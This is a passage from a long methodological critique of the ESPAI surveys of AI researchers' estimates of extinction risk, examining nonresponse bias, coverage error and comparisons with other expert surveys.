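In one place, the journal article also mistakenly refers to the share of respondents who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. The abstract correctly uses "at least". The difference matters because so many people answer in round numbers. If 51% had given more than 10% on the loss-of-control question, the median would have been above 10%.

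Campaigners can report the survey carefully. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* comes from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns of human extinction from AI. It refers to 48% of "respondents", keeps the qualifier "at least", and quotes the survey's own category, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". But it wrongly describes the surveyed authors as conference "attendees" and gives their number as 738, when 559 answered that question. It also uses the 2022 figure, although the share was ten points lower in 2023.

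### A more accurate headline

Gizmodo's headline could have been "Most AI researchers in survey see at least a 5% chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity". This is eight words longer, but it limits the claim to people who took part, restores "at least", and includes both outcomes. It also doesn't depend on choosing the most or least alarming of the four questions, because Grace and colleagues found that a majority answered 5% or above on each. The article could add that 15% of the researchers invited took part.

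The wording of Harris's claim needs the same corrections, but AI Impacts found a similar figure among respondents when it repeated the loss-of-control question in 2023.

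## Were worried researchers more likely to respond?

ESPAI's results describe only the researchers who replied. In 2023, about 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached did not take part, and nobody knows what most of them think. If worried researchers were more likely to respond than their colleagues, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

### How nonresponse distorts a result

Imagine 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are "worried", meaning they see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others take a survey, it gets 60 worried respondents and 80 others. Worried researchers would then make up 43% of respondents, more than double their true share of 20%. The response rate would be 14%, close to ESPAI's in 2023.

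A survey with the same response rate could also be exactly right. If 14% of each group had replied, there would be 28 worried respondents and 112 others, giving the correct share of 20%. *Against All Odds*, an article on random samples and falling response rates, explains that nonresponse causes no bias if people's answers are uncorrelated with their probability of responding.

One number captures the difference between the two cases. Let k be how many times likelier the worried are to respond than everyone else, so that k is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. The correction is simplest in odds, meaning the number of worried people divided by the number of others:

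true odds = respondents' odds ÷ k

In the first case, the respondents' odds are 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. Dividing by 3 gives 0.25, the odds in the population of 200 worried researchers and 800 others. The share is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so 0.25 ÷ 1.25 gives 20%.

The response rate doesn't appear in this formula, but it limits how large k can be. If everyone responds, k must be 1, but when only 15% do, it could be almost anything. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Those respondents were about 6% of everyone invited, so the share of all invitees who held that view could be anywhere from 6%, if no nonrespondent agreed, to 91%, if every nonrespondent did. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the nonrespondents.

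Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, combined 59 studies designed to measure the bias that nonresponse causes. According to a report from the US National Academies, they found very little correlation between a study's nonresponse rate and the size of the bias. *Issues Facing the Field* (2008), by a large group of survey methodologists, also describes nonresponse rates as "poor indicators" of error, although the public has learned to treat them as a mark of quality.

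Later evidence is less reassuring. *Against All Odds* cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers by Cornesse and Bosnjak, which found more bias where response rates were lower. Either way, an average over other surveys can't show how biased this one is, so a 15% response rate is a reason to look for evidence about k.

### How strong the effect would have to be

The table applies the formula to two results from the 2023 five-outcome question. Grace and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and 57.8% gave it at least a 5% chance. In each column, k compares people at or above that threshold with those below it.

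| k | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (the worried respond less) | 48% | 67% |
| 1 (no bias) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.37 | 31% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 31% |

A small difference in response rates could make the 5% median wrong for the field as a whole. The median holds only if at least half of all researchers would answer 5% or more, which stops being true once k passes about 1.37. That corresponds to response rates of about 17% in the more worried group and 13% among the others, a plausible gap for a survey on a controversial subject.

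The median would still be above zero. At least 64% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a nonzero probability. For the true median to be zero, those people would have to be almost 1.8 times as likely to respond as the people who answered 0%.

The weaker claim that a substantial minority of researchers see a serious risk is much harder to overturn. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others (k = 3), about one researcher in six would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That would require about a third of the worried researchers to have replied, compared with 11% of the others.

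The share of respondents giving at least 10% on the direct questions rose from about 47% in 2023 to about 51% in 2024. Under the formula, an increase in k of about 17% between the two surveys would be enough to explain this rise, even if no researcher had changed their mind.

### What people knew when they decided

Worry can affect who responds only if people have some idea what the survey is about. The 2023 invitation was vague, but it linked to earlier surveys. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that these links revealed little about the questions on risk. The abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones, and she doubts that many people read far enough into the 2022 results to find the questions on extinction. She may underestimate how visible those questions were, since the summary on the 2022 results page highlights a result about extremely bad outcomes.

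Most people who didn't respond never opened the survey (about 15,200 of those with working addresses), so its questions can't have put them off. Their opinions could have affected whether they responded only if they recognised the organisers, remembered an earlier round, followed the links, or found the future of AI more or less interesting than other people do.

Interest in the subject could bias the results even if nobody responded out of worry. Researchers who expect AI to transform the world may be more likely to answer a survey about "the future of AI progress" than those who expect modest improvements. They may also give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

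Grace has a reasonable argument that recognition of AI Impacts didn't drive up the results. Recognition should be more common among researchers who studied in the United States than among those who studied in Asia, so the American-educated group should have given higher answers if recognition mattered. But the Asian-educated group had a median of 10% on the direct questions, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe.

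The 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing had a chance to react to its contents. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. In the extreme case that all 492 left because they considered an extremely bad outcome less than 5% likely, counting them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. But many of them probably left before the third page, and people abandon surveys for many reasons, so the real effect must be far smaller.

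Few people dropped out or skipped questions after answering at least one, so there was little room for bias at that stage. Grace tested the worst case by supposing that the least concerned 5% had dropped out, and that the least concerned 5% of the remainder had skipped the direct question on extinction. The medians for both types of question would still be 5%.

She also argues that if the subject of extinction had put many researchers off starting the survey, more respondents would have quit when they reached it. This is only moderately persuasive, because respondents who had got that far had a $50 reward as a reason to finish, while sceptics who guessed the subject from the invitation would never have started.

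The completion rate rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023, which provides better evidence about dropouts. If sceptics had been leaving the 2022 survey before the direct questions, the answers to those questions should have been lower in 2023, when more people finished. They hardly changed, but the 2022 sample was small, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Who replied and who did not

To find out how nonrespondents differed, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They then used public information to make their best guess at each person's gender, region, number of citations, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Four groups turned out to be underrepresented:

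| Group | Relative response | What those who replied thought |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of all respondents |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% | Median of 10% on the direct questions for those who had studied in Asia |

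Grace and colleagues changed how they described the percentages for industry researchers and women between versions of the paper. In the preprint, they wrote that industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond as the average. In the journal, they wrote that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. If the journal's wording is correct, industry researchers were about 65% as likely to respond as the average, which is only slightly different.

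A trait such as gender biases the results only if it affects both who responds and what they answer. Women respond less often and have somewhat different opinions, so their underrepresentation causes some bias, but the effect is small because they make up only about a tenth of the field. If women were 10% of the people invited and 7% of respondents, and none of them gave an extremely bad outcome even a 10% chance, correcting for their lower response rate would reduce the share of respondents who did from 38% to 37%.

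Correcting for industry researchers would change the median even less, since it is the same in both groups. Highly cited researchers were slightly more likely than average to give at least 5%, so adding more of them would slightly raise the share of respondents who did. This weakens the worry that their absence inflates the results, a concern that Margaret Mitchell's remark about senior people might raise.

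Respondents who had spent longer in their current field were somewhat less worried. An extremely bad outcome was given at least a 5% chance by 48.0% of those with at least 20 years in the field, 51.4% of those with at least ten and 54.4% of those with at least five. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference, which is fair for citations but too strong for years of experience. They don't report how response rates varied with years in the field, so it's unclear whether this raised the overall result.

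Grace thinks the underrepresentation of researchers from Asia lowered the survey's risk estimates, the opposite of the bias critics fear, because this group gives higher estimates. She may be right, but the evidence is mixed. Respondents educated in Asia gave higher answers to the direct questions, but their median for an extremely bad outcome on the five-outcome question was 5%, the same as for other respondents. The journal article also compares response by where researchers are now but opinion by where they took their first degree, so someone who studied in Beijing and works in California counts as Asian only in the comparison of opinions.

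The comparison makes it unlikely that gender, employer, region or citations are responsible for the 5% median. It can't detect selection by opinion within these groups, because the nonrespondents' web pages listed their jobs and publications but not their opinions of AI risk, which are what the critics want to know. If worried women answered and unconcerned women didn't, giving more weight to the women who answered would make the bias worse.

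### Researchers who had barely thought about the subject

Grace's strongest evidence on whether people's opinions affected who responded comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who chose "very little" might not remember ever thinking about it, and those who chose "a little" had had it come up in conversation a few times. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, and probably don't know who AI Impacts are. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace reports that their median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, compared with 9% for people who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal".

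This rules out the popular explanation that the median is 5% because people who work on AI safety responded in large numbers, though Grace accepts that they are probably overrepresented. A few people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. Grace and colleagues name Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, among the participants and also thank him for help with the research.

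Too few respondents had a particular interest in the subject to create the result. Only 10.3% had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, the category described as having such an interest. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and were removed from the sample, 53% of the remaining respondents would still give at least 5%, so the median would not fall.

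Respondents who had thought little about the question may still differ from colleagues who didn't respond. Someone can find it plausible that AI will go badly without having spent much time on the question, and may be a little more curious about a survey on AI's future as a result. That would raise this group's answers too. The comparison also can't show how many sceptics with firm opinions refused to take part. Dietterich had thought about the subject enough to object to the questions, so if he had answered, he would probably have been in the group with more thought, which the calculation leaves out.

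Another comparison by amount of thought shows a larger difference but is unreliable. A table in both versions of the paper shows that 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. A second table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome. The tables contradict each other, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%.

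Mixed-up labels wouldn't explain the conflict. The first table gives four percentages, covering extremely good and extremely bad outcomes for two groups, and two of them are above half. Only one of the four matching medians in the second table is above 10%. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%. The second table's medians fit the survey's other results, so the percentages are probably wrong, but confirming this would require recalculating both tables from the published answers. Until then, neither table is good evidence that thinking about AI risk makes researchers more worried. The medians of 5% and 9% come from the direct questions and don't depend on either table.

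### People who refused

Dietterich is the best-documented case of someone who declined ESPAI because of his opinions, and two of the twelve nonrespondents who gave reasons in 2024 had similar motives. Grace writes in the FAQ that, based on this tiny poll, such refusals might account for roughly 10% of nonrespondents. She thinks that is unlikely, and that the effect on the results would be small anyway.

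The numbers support her, but only narrowly. Suppose 10% of nonrespondents declined because they consider the danger negligible, and the rest think like respondents. The true share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would be 53%, so the median would not change. If the 10% were 16% instead, the share would be exactly half. Two out of twelve is 17%, but the poll is too small to distinguish between 10% and 16%. People who explain why they won't take a survey are also an unusual group.

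The philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent an earlier questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, which they describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised the ambitions of AI research for decades, refused on principle to answer it. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he replied. He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided, and that merely writing such questions showed bias.

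Müller and Bostrom had expected this problem, so their letter to leading researchers asked people to respond even if they thought the exercise was futile. But the letter also said that the answers would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so anyone suspicious of the subject knew what they were being asked to support. ESPAI's vaguer invitation gave people like Dreyfus less to object to.

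After Dreyfus's refusal, Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what other nonrespondents thought. They chose 28 at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of highly cited AI researchers, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, including two from the highly cited list. Those two expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average, which gives no support to the idea that nonrespondents were more sceptical about timing. Müller and Bostrom rightly say the sample is too small for a confident judgment, and they didn't compare answers about risk.

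Unequal response rates changed a result in the same survey. Two of its four groups had attended conferences that the organisers ran or hosted, and their response rates were 49% and 65% respectively. The rates in the other two groups were 10% and 29%. The groups that replied more were also more worried, and respondents gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower that average to about 12%. ESPAI's underrepresented groups don't differ nearly as much in their opinions, but a bias of this size can happen in surveys on this subject.

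### The argument over 15%

When AI Impacts posted the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters argued in detail about the response rate. One of them, lilly, was part of the movement and wanted to believe the results, but was unwilling to change their mind because of a survey that 85% of people had ignored. Lilly argued that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about risk, so they might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

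Grace and colleagues had defended the response rate by citing a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, in which the median response rate of 199 surveys was 26% and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. Lilly rejected this defence, arguing that few large surveys pay people $50, so ESPAI should have done better than average, and that many expert surveys may not be very useful. Lilly added that leading medical journals generally ask for response rates of at least 60%.

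Hamilton's figures show that a 15% response rate isn't unusual, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased. Groves and Peytcheva's results suggest that a survey can fall far short of the journals' 60% threshold and still be accurate, so missing the threshold doesn't show that the results are wrong.

A second commenter asked lilly how large the bias might be. This commenter estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the 40% who gave at least a 10% chance might really be 20%. The exact figure is 18%, because dividing the respondents' odds of 0.67 by three gives odds of 0.22. The commenter found a threefold difference implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates differed about 1.5-fold between academics and industry researchers, and between junior and senior ones, and the commenter thought a similar difference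 by opinion was a reasonable guess. The 40% might then really be 30% or 50%, depending on the direction of the bias.

This reasoning is sensible, but it is less reassuring about ESPAI than the commenter seemed to think. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond (k = 1.5), the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 48%, and the median would drop below 5%. The estimate of 1.5 is also an analogy from industry researchers, who may reply less because they are busy or because their employers discourage it. Their response rate is therefore weak evidence of how views on AI risk affect whether someone responds.

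Grace replied that the invitation hadn't been so specific about the topic, and asked, fairly, why lilly's impression of the field should be less biased than the survey. Lilly's main evidence was conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom said the results didn't match what friends and colleagues in the field thought. People choose their friends, and the professors' circles are a much less systematic sample than the survey's 2,778 respondents. But the weakness of lilly's evidence that researchers are unconcerned doesn't make the survey more reliable.

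The evidence makes it unlikely that worried researchers responded at three times the rate of others. The invitation was vague, few people quit after seeing the questions, and respondents with little interest in the subject gave the same median as everyone else. But the evidence can't rule out a rate 1.4 or 1.5 times as high. So the claim that a large minority of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome is fairly secure, while the 5% figure for the typical researcher could easily be a few points too high.

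### A test that could settle it

Lilly proposed inviting about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering them $100 each. Even if 30% took part, this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 AI Impacts would have owed if all its 2023 respondents had taken the $50. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, the response rate had fallen. She gave no figures, and lilly doubted the fall was more than chance. In the FAQ two years later, Grace suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect.

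A smaller sample with a much larger payment would be better still. Suppose AI Impacts picked 400 researchers at random from its list, offered each of them $500 to answer two or three questions, and followed up by telephone. If 70% took part, it would get 280 responses for $140,000. The margin of error on a share near half would be about six percentage points, just precise enough to distinguish 58% from 50%. If 58% of those 280 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the true share among all 400 would be between 41% and 71%, whatever the people who didn't respond thought. The invitation would have to come from an organisation with no known position on AI risk, because some sceptics would otherwise refuse however much they were offered.

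AI Impacts may already have data for a rougher test, from its 2023 experiment on payment. If worried researchers are more willing to respond without payment, the unpaid group should have given higher estimates of the risk than the paid group. AI Impacts offered the unpaid group payment too after a few days, so the comparison would have to use the answers that arrived before then. There may be too few of those to detect anything but a large difference.

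Public statements could also be used to estimate k. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and many AI researchers signed it. AI Impacts could check which of the people it invited had signed, and whether they were more likely to respond than those who hadn't. The result would not give k for the field as a whole, because signatories are more worried than most researchers and those who didn't sign are not necessarily sceptics. It would still show whether response varied with opinion, which a comparison of jobs and citations can't do.

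## Does the answer depend on which experts are asked?

Even if everyone AI Impacts invited had replied, eliminating nonresponse bias, ESPAI would still describe only the people on its list. Survey researchers use the term "coverage error" for error caused by an incomplete list. Larger payments and more reminders can't reduce it, because people who aren't on the list never get an invitation.

Coverage error is more serious when claims are about broader groups. AI Impacts' list is nearly complete for "authors at six leading AI venues". It is less complete for "AI researchers" and poor for "experts on AI", a label that could include lawyers, sociologists and engineers who have never written a paper.

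### Who is missing from the list

Four of ESPAI's six venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) concentrate on machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly. The large specialist conferences on computer vision, language and robotics are absent, although many of their authors also publish at the six. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) drew on 165,226 authors whose AI papers were posted to a preprint repository over about four years. ESPAI's 21,800 names come from a single year, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but most people who write AI papers are clearly not on ESPAI's list.

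People who build AI systems but never publish are missing too. Industry researchers who publish gave the same median as academics, which is weak evidence about their colleagues who don't. The direction of any bias is unclear, because someone who joins a leading AI company may be unusually convinced that powerful AI is coming soon, but may also have a financial reason to play down its dangers.

Margaret Mitchell complained about a different omission, that of the conferences FAccT and AIES. In a report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025), the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell write that these conferences grew out of a community concerned with AI's immediate harms, while another community worried about what more capable systems might do later. Some in the first community suspect companies of stressing extreme outcomes to make their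 products seem important and to divert attention from harms they already cause. Researchers who publish at FAccT and AIES would therefore probably give lower risk estimates than ESPAI's respondents, though none of the surveys in this section sampled them separately.

Adding authors from the two conferences would hardly change the median, because the conferences publish only a few hundred papers a year between them. Suppose AI Impacts had added 1,000 of these authors to its 20,066 addresses, they had responded at the same rate as everyone else, and all of them had given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. The share of respondents giving at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 55%. Lowering the share to half would take about 3,100 such authors.

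This answers the criticism that leaving out FAccT and AIES inflated the 5% figure. It doesn't address the view that people who study AI's harms understand the subject better, because a small group has little influence on the result of a survey that counts every answer equally, however much its members know.

### Did the four new venues change anything?

Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,375 had published only at the four venues that AI Impacts added that year. Grace and colleagues write that these respondents and the rest had similar opinions, but their published detailed comparison covers only forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. Those forecasts were close, differing by about three months for HLMI and by less than seven months for all but three of the milestones. The largest gap, about six years, was for the automation of every occupation, which respondents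 expected to be about 93 years away.

Groups with similar forecasts about timing may still have different views about extinction. The share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and adding respondents from new venues could in principle have caused the fall. If the share among NeurIPS and ICML authors had stayed at 48%, the share among the others would have to be about 24%. Such a large difference should also have lowered the answers to the direct questions, which hardly changed, so the new venues probably don't explain most of the fall. Anyone could check this with the anonymised answers, if those include each respondent's venue.

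### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom provide the best evidence that the choice of experts matters, because they asked four groups the same questions. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their five-outcome question was much like ESPAI's, with "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" as the worst outcome.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Mean for existential catastrophe | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
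|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% | 50% |

The pooled average probability of a catastrophe was about 22% for the first two groups and about 7% for the other two. Everyone answered the same question, so wording can't explain this threefold gap. Unequal response rates probably don't explain it either. If unconcerned people tend to ignore such surveys, the groups with low response rates should look more worried than they are, so full participation would have widened the gap.

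All four groups put the date for a 50% chance of HLMI between 2040 and 2050, so different expectations about timing don't explain the gap either. They disagreed more about what would happen next, and the group most confident that superintelligence would soon follow was also the most worried.

Müller and Bostrom's division of the groups into theoretical and technical doesn't fit well, since by their own account the vast majority of people at the general-intelligence conferences do technical work. These people stood out for their interest in building machines with general intelligence, a goal most AI researchers had put aside. The result from the philosophy conference is harder to explain, because its participants were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily, yet they put the probability of a catastrophe at 18%. Evidently, people can be concerned about the long-run effects of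 HLMI without being enthusiastic about how quickly it will arrive.

The most cited authors are the group most like ESPAI's respondents, and their mean of 8% is close to the 9% that ESPAI found in 2023 for extremely bad outcomes. Their mean comes from 29 answers and the surveys define HLMI differently, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it doesn't suggest that a survey of eminent researchers would produce a much lower figure than ESPAI's.

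### The same conferences, but a median of 2%

A 2019 survey shows how much answers can vary even when the population barely changes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) describes the survey, which contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts had used in 2016, and received 524 responses (20%). It also recontacted ESPAI's 2016 respondents. Across both groups, 373 people answered the five-outcome question, which was worded almost the same way as ESPAI's. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI.

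Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A median of 2% means that at least half of the 373 respondents answered 2% or less, whereas only 42% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents answered below 5%.

The lower answer may partly reflect how the machine was defined. Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents about "human-level" machine intelligence, which can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a weaker machine than ESPAI's HLMI and should be easier to control. But when Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys in the same way, the forecast dates were similar. Their respondents gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2060, and the 2016 respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2058. The stronger wording may therefore not have had much effect on the expected danger either.

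Differences in who replied could also have contributed. Respondents in 2019 were less cited than nonrespondents and more likely to be academics, but neither trait made much difference to ESPAI's median in 2023.

Whatever the cause, two surveys of authors from the same conferences, run by overlapping teams, had medians that differed by a factor of 2.5. A difference of that size between surveys of two separate populations is therefore poor evidence that the populations disagree.

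### Surveys that did not ask for a probability

Most other surveys of AI experts can't be directly compared with ESPAI, because they asked about something else. The best-known dispute over this began in September 2016, when Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* in MIT Technology Review. He had asked 193 AAAI fellows, all distinguished researchers, when they thought superintelligence would be achieved. Eighty (41%) answered. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

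Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. They were right, because a researcher can expect superintelligence in fifty years and still think it will be dangerous. ESPAI's 2016 respondents, for example, thought HLMI was about 45 years away and still saw a risk. Only the quarter of fellows who answered "never" had ruled out a danger from superintelligence, and Etzioni's result is otherwise compatible with ESPAI's. His poll does show that many eminent researchers will answer a survey if it is short enough.

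Müller and Bostrom recount that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial". Michie's answer options don't translate into percentages, but recent campaigning evidently didn't create the division in the field.

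Five newer surveys asked about related subjects. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed authors at computational linguistics conferences, and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed computer science professors. Grace and colleagues summarise both surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues describe two more, in which Bao and colleagues surveyed AI scientists and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed AI experts. AAAI surveyed its own community for its 2025 report, including a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

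| Survey | Who answered | Response rate, where known | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 computational linguistics authors | 5% | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| Generation Lab, 2023 | 216 computer science professors | – | Where we will end up with AI | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
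| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | 8% | The risks and benefits of AI | 41% saw high risks and high benefits, 21% were positive, 10% sceptical |
| Pew, 2025 | 1,013 AI experts in the United States | – | AI's effect on the country over 20 years | 56% positive, against 17% of the public |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 people, about a fifth of them students | – | Whether to put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly | 77% said yes |

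The linguistics survey comes closest to asking about extinction. Its 36% is close to the 41% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance on the 100-year question, but the similarity may mean little. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave humanity in charge of its future, so more people should accept that AI could cause a catastrophe that bad. But a researcher who puts the chance at 5% might not call it "plausible". These differences affect the result in opposite ways, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The linguistics survey's 5% response rate also leaves more room for nonresponse bias than ESPAI's did.

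The finding that 72% of professors were optimistic is consistent with ESPAI, in which 68% of respondents were net optimists and many of those optimists still saw a real risk. Bao and colleagues, who did not use probabilities, also found that the largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Pew's finding that experts are far more positive than the public therefore doesn't mean that experts dismiss the danger.

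AAAI's survey is useful because people on several sides of the argument helped to produce it. The report's panel included Etzioni, Russell and ESPAI's critic Thomas Dietterich. AAAI reports that 75% of those who answered the section on ethics and safety named misinformation as one of the most pressing ethical challenges, followed by privacy at 59% and responsibility at 49%. False information was also the top concern in ESPAI, which had a very different origin. However, respondents to AAAI's survey could skip topics that didn't interest them, and most of the percentages in the ethics and safety section are consistent with only about 160 respondents.

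TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports another AAAI result, that 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place. This is an answer about policy, and someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster might still oppose a halt because they expect great benefits, think a halt would fail, or believe that safety mechanisms can come only from further research.

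Together, these surveys neither confirm nor contradict ESPAI's figures, but they make it less likely that ESPAI sampled an unusually pessimistic group of AI researchers.

### What happens when the sample consists of worried people

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk work, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the typical answer in the 2023 ESPAI survey.

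Most of this gap must come from who was asked, because ESPAI's 100-year question covers nearly the same outcomes over a slightly longer period, and its median in 2023 was 5%. But some of the gap has other causes. The summit's question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics, and one participant wrote that most of their probability came from such causes. The surveys were also separated by more than two years of rapid AI progress, and ESPAI's median on its general question had reached 10% by December 2024.

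Worried specialists don't always give such high figures. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an earlier survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett of people working in AI safety and governance. Respondents' median estimate for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, with answers from 0.1% to 100%. This is no higher than the median ESPAI respondents gave in 2023 on the loss-of-control question. The median may have been this low because the danger seemed more distant at the time, or because the sample included ordinary staff as well as leaders. So even people who work on AI safety are a varied group with differing opinions.

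In the 2023 ESPAI, 42% of respondents gave an answer below 5%, the lowest answer given at the summit. This is another sign that ESPAI didn't mainly reach people like those who answered at the summit.

### Who are the right experts?

Most headlines claim that AI researchers see a certain level of risk. AI researchers are the right population to survey for that claim, and ESPAI's list is a reasonable though incomplete sample of them. Choosing whom to ask is harder if the goal is to learn how large the risk actually is, because three kinds of specialist could reasonably be asked.

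People who build AI know how their systems work and how often they behave unexpectedly. That knowledge is relevant because whether engineers will be able to control a much more capable system is partly a technical question. Grace and colleagues argue that researchers' familiarity with the technology and its past progress makes their guesses informative. They also concede that researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and may know little about the politics and economics that will shape how AI develops. Many researchers have also given the subject little thought, which Conitzer and Russell trace to the field's history. After several periods in which AI fell short of its promises and lost credibility, researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom took over that task.

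AI researchers seem to think that much public concern about AI risk is confused, but that a serious problem exists anyway. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, 54% rated the danger that advanced AI will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" as a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

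Scholars who study AI's harms know what happens when companies, police forces and welfare agencies use these systems. That knowledge is relevant because ESPAI's direct questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Humanity could lose control of its future by gradually handing decisions to machines, or because a small group uses AI to seize power, and a researcher who trains image classifiers has no special insight into either. The scholars' knowledge is less relevant to a sudden loss of control over a highly capable system, since evidence about biased hiring software is of little use in judging whether engineers could switch such a system off. Many of these scholars also object to speculating about extinction at all, so they might not respond to a survey designed to include them.

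People who study existential risk have read the arguments and the objections to them, which most people who build AI haven't. Such knowledge is ordinarily reason enough to rely on specialists, as people do for earthquakes. But researchers who find the arguments about existential risk unconvincing rarely make a career of them, so those who remain would be worried whether or not the arguments were good. Earthquake specialists also choose their subject because they think it matters, but they can keep checking their estimates against actual earthquakes. No one has yet been able to check an estimate of human extinction this way, and even professional forecasters, who give much lower figures, have no record on events of this kind.

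O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed. They recommend scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in the assessment. That advice applies both to employees of AI companies and to risk researchers whose grants depend on donors who fear extinction.

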